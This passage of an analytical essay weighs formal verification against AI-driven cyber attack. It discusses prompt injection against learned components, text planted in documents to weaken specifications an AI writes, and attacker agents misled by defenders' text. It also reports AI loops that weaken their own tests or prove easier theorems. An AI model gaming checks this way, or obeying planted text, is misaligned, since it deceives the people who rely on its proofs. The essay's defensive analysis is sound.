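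The resilience essay gives three to ten times as the most plausible speed-up over the next few years, but this estimate is based on evidence from 2025 and may prove too cautious. In *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure*, Galois lists the remaining weaknesses as breaking problems into parts, finding invariants, repairing failed proofs and completing long tasks.

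### Software that nobody can specify

Even if proofs were easy to produce, they would not help much with software that lacks a specification. Galois itself makes this point in *Specifications Don't Exist*. Verifying GCC, a widely used compiler, would be extremely expensive, but engineers know roughly how to do it because they know what a compiler should do. Nobody has a comparable definition of what a web browser should do.

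The company learned this over several years of formalising the PDF document format for SafeDocs, a DARPA programme. The resulting specification neither matched the behaviour of real PDF readers nor settled how they should behave. Users tend to blame the reader when a file won't open, so each reader repairs faulty files in its own way, and a large share of real files are neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. The article predicts that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, engineers will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck.

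However, even a very incomplete specification can rule out attacks that its authors never thought of. Suppose engineers have proved that a heating controller never lets a room exceed 25 degrees, whatever messages it receives. If some message let an attacker run any program on the controller, the attacker could run one that leaves the heater on until the room exceeds 25 degrees. That contradicts the proof, so no such message exists. The engineers don't have to mention attackers in the specification or know how the takeover would have worked. The same reasoning applies to any proven property that the attacker's program could violate.

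This is a strong argument for verification, provided the proof covers the code as it runs. Verification doesn't protect anything the property leaves out. For example, an attacker who can falsify the temperature readings might keep the heater off all winter without taking over the controller.

The argument extends to learned components, even ones with poisoned training data, if the proof holds for every output they might give. A neural network can safely propose a target temperature if ordinary code keeps the heater within the limit. But when safety depends on the network being right, as when it locates a helicopter's landing pad, the proof needs a specification for the network too.

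### Proofs about the AI itself

Guaranteed Safe AI is a research proposal intended to meet this need. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) describes its three parts as a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that proves the AI safe according to both. The claim to be proved is written E, M ⊨ P, where E is the world model, M is the AI and P is the safety specification.

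Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verifiers. Among other objections, Hatfield-Dodds also says that proofs don't apply to the real program if they treat its rounded arithmetic as exact. The networks built to deceive verifiers support the point about arithmetic, and the 2026 verification competition still included no network with billions of parameters.

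He also argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather study specific threats directly. One proposal he criticises would require DNA synthesis machines to prove that each sequence is safe for humans, which he thinks would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

This objection is more serious for some tasks than others. A few equations describe how aircraft move, but nobody has a comparable model of taxiway images or incoming email. Guaranteed Safe AI therefore looks most promising where engineers can already describe a system's surroundings precisely.

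Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making AI itself safe. He doubts that ordinary programs can match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so people will keep using learned components for those tasks.

### Do attackers keep a way in?

The objection to large-scale verification can be set out in four steps:

1. Proofs remove exploitable flaws from code.
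2. The systems that use this code give authority to learned components.
3. Outsiders can steer those components through their input.
4. Attackers therefore keep a way in, however much code is verified.

Proofs remove flaws, within their assumptions. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, writes that even a superintelligent AI could not break provably secure software directly. Defenders would have the smaller job of making sure the assumptions hold, such as that the hardware is reliable. But people also have to adopt the software. According to the resilience essay, developers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for encrypting internet connections, and it remains much less popular than the unverified OpenSSL.

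Copilot and Cline do give authority to learned components, but engineers can choose not to. In a summary, CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Lohn works, leaves designers, buyers and users to decide how much of this risk to accept. CSET notes that AI can replace known human weaknesses, but that AI components are often vulnerable themselves. It also warns that removing manual controls could make it harder to keep systems working during an attack. Withholding authority also has a drawback, since FIDES completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent.

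Ample evidence shows that outsiders can steer learned components. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a report on American military software, warns that adversarial inputs made for one neural network often work on others trained for similar tasks. It adds that reviewing a model's code provides little evidence of safety. Lohn points out that people can be tricked too, but that an attacker can test billions of tricks on a copy of a model, which isn't possible with a person. Steering a model requires access to its input, however, so one that reads only a factory's own temperature logs is much harder to reach than one that reads email from strangers.

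Fooling a model isn't the same as taking over the system around it, so the conclusion is narrower than the objection suggests. If the surrounding code enforces a policy on every action, an attacker who fully controls the model can take only the actions the policy allows. The payment agent could pay a false invoice from a listed supplier, but it couldn't send the money to anyone else. Attackers therefore keep a useful way in only where the model's permitted actions, or the false information it can pass on, are enough for their purpose. This is true of many agents now in use.

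### Which side gains

Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, without trying to decide which side has the overall advantage. One argument for attackers is that they need only one success. Verification weakens this argument by removing many of their chances, while a poorly confined learned component strengthens it again. One argument for defenders is that they determine the digital terrain. They can choose verified components and decide what a model may do. Attackers may also have to penetrate every layer of defence, so one verified layer can protect a system even if an attacker has fooled its model. Lohn concludes that cyber conflict is too varied for a single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders.

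*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes an earlier analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, in which an attacker and a defender both search a fixed system for flaws. When both sides increase their effort, this at first helps the attacker, who probably finds flaws the defender has missed. With enough effort, the defender finds and fixes all the flaws, so further effort favours defence. A proof is a way to reach the point where no flaws of a particular class remain.

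This analysis fits learned components badly because it assumes a finite number of flaws that the defender can remove one at a time. A language model may be vulnerable to an enormous number of different texts, and training it to resist one doesn't reliably protect it against the rest. The defender may therefore never eliminate these vulnerabilities, however much it spends on searching for them. Spending on limiting what the model is authorized to do is more likely to produce a lasting advantage.

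Murphy and Stone object that most organisations are not in this race. These "trailing-edge organizations", as they call them, rely on old software and have few security staff. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Many trailing-edge organisations have escaped attack until now because attackers had limited time, but AI reduces the work each attack takes.

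Such firms won't verify their own software. They might still benefit if their suppliers verified widely used parts, because those parts would need fewer urgent patches. But somebody would have to install the verified versions first, and old systems may be unable to run them.

### What a proof checker misses

If people are too slow to verify software on a large scale, they may also be too slow to write all the specifications. Suppose a hospital asks an AI to write a function that decides who may open a patient's record, along with a specification and a proof. The hospital wants only the staff treating a patient to have access. The AI could make several kinds of mistake:

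| Mistake | Does the proof checker catch it? |
|---|---|
| A step in the proof doesn't follow from the earlier ones | Yes |
| The code admits someone whom the specification excludes | Yes |
| The specification admits everyone who works at the hospital | No |
| The specification permits a function that refuses everyone | No |
| The theorem covers only requests that can never occur | No |
| The proof relies on a false assumption that the AI added | Only if the checker reports added assumptions and someone reads them |

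The hospital therefore doesn't have to trust the AI that writes the proof, because a correct checker will reject every invalid proof, even if the AI fails repeatedly or tries to cheat. But the checker has no information about what the hospital wanted. Pesce (2026) writes in *Defending the Loop* that "nothing can guarantee that a specification satisfies its author".

Pesce also warns that an automated loop will weaken its own tests if it has permission to change them. Similarly, an AI that can't prove a theorem may prove an easier one instead. The hospital can reduce this risk by approving the specification before the AI starts the proof, and by checking the specification against examples, such as a nurse from another ward who should not have access. Automatic checks help less, as the empty rule in the PocketFlow experiment showed.

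Some benchmarks measure specification writing separately. The best model on Verina in 2025 wrote accurate specifications for 51.0% of tasks, far more often than it completed a proof. CLEVER requires the AI's specification to match one it hasn't seen. A company can't apply the same test to new software, because it has no correct specification to compare with. According to the National Academies' report, requirements in ordinary language are often ambiguous, and there is no reason to expect AI to deal with this better than people do.

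An AI that writes specifications also has its own attack surface. Galois uses AI to turn documents, policies and vulnerability reports into specifications for verifying networks. If an outsider wrote one of those documents, text planted in it might lead the AI to produce a weaker specification, and a proof based on that specification would still be valid. This attack is hypothetical, but it shows that human attention is most needed on the specifications. An AI that writes proofs can stay outside the trusted computing base, but one that writes specifications is part of it unless someone competent checks the results.

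### Attackers' agents read planted text too

Attackers, too, increasingly rely on AI agents. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. According to Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, the attacker named the target and asked an agent to find a way in, with very little further instruction. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how a program built its database queries. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave such decisions to agents.

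An agent like this has to read material the defender controls, such as web pages, file names and error messages. Lohn thinks both offensive and defensive agents will probably be vulnerable to subversion. A defender could in principle plant text that wastes the agent's time or leads it to reveal information about its operator. Many attackers use older open models, which may be easier to mislead than the most resistant new ones.

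The weakness therefore affects both sides, but probably not equally. If an attacker's agent is misled, the attacker can start a new session and try again. A defender's agent works on live systems, where a mistake can cause the disruption the agent was meant to prevent. David Chismon, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives two examples, a patch that takes down a company's VPN and a firewall rule that blocks its business. He concludes that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Attackers also get a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or doesn't, while defensive work often has no such signal.

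Attackers can protect their agents with the same filters and policy checks that defenders use. Planted text may also reach the wrong agent, as Alibaba Cloud's prompts did.

These difficulties matter for Britain's planned Cyber Shield. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes a system of "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against threats in real time. The plan includes government networks and critical infrastructure. A blue agent would have to examine traffic and files produced by attackers, so text they planted could reach it directly. If the agent could also reconfigure a network, the defence would give that power to a learned component that attackers can try to steer. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising reports for human analysts, and judging each action partly by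 how far its effects reach and whether it can be reversed.

### How much turns on this today

In November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), described attackers using tools originally built for authorised security testing. According to Johnson, the NCSC found that cyber security best practice and properly applied technical controls could prevent "nearly everything the NCSC has seen". Martin (2026) adds in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses were new and that the attacks were noisy and so easy to detect, although future tools may be stealthier.

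Most of this conflict does not seem to depend on proofs or on learned components in defenders' systems. The NCSC's examples are a forgotten key and an unprotected interface, which an agent can now find in minutes. A proof about a program's code would not remove a key that somebody left exposed. A proof could have prevented the flaw in Argentina, but so could the long-established practice of sending user input to the database as data. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

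The finding is limited evidence about prompt injection, because the NCSC was reporting on attacks carried out with AI agents, not attacks on them. A leak like EchoLeak might also go unnoticed, since the software would appear to be working normally. Attackers have little reason to study a company's language model while an easier way in exists. As organisations fix their basic weaknesses, attackers may turn to learned components more often.

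Attackers may also turn to flaws that nobody has found yet. On 1 December, a week after the November post, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, and that the test contained no planted flaw. The NCSC's immediate advice was to reduce what organisations expose to the internet and to patch faster. If attackers gain the same ability, good practice will give less protection against flaws that have no patch, and proofs about widely used code will become more valuable.
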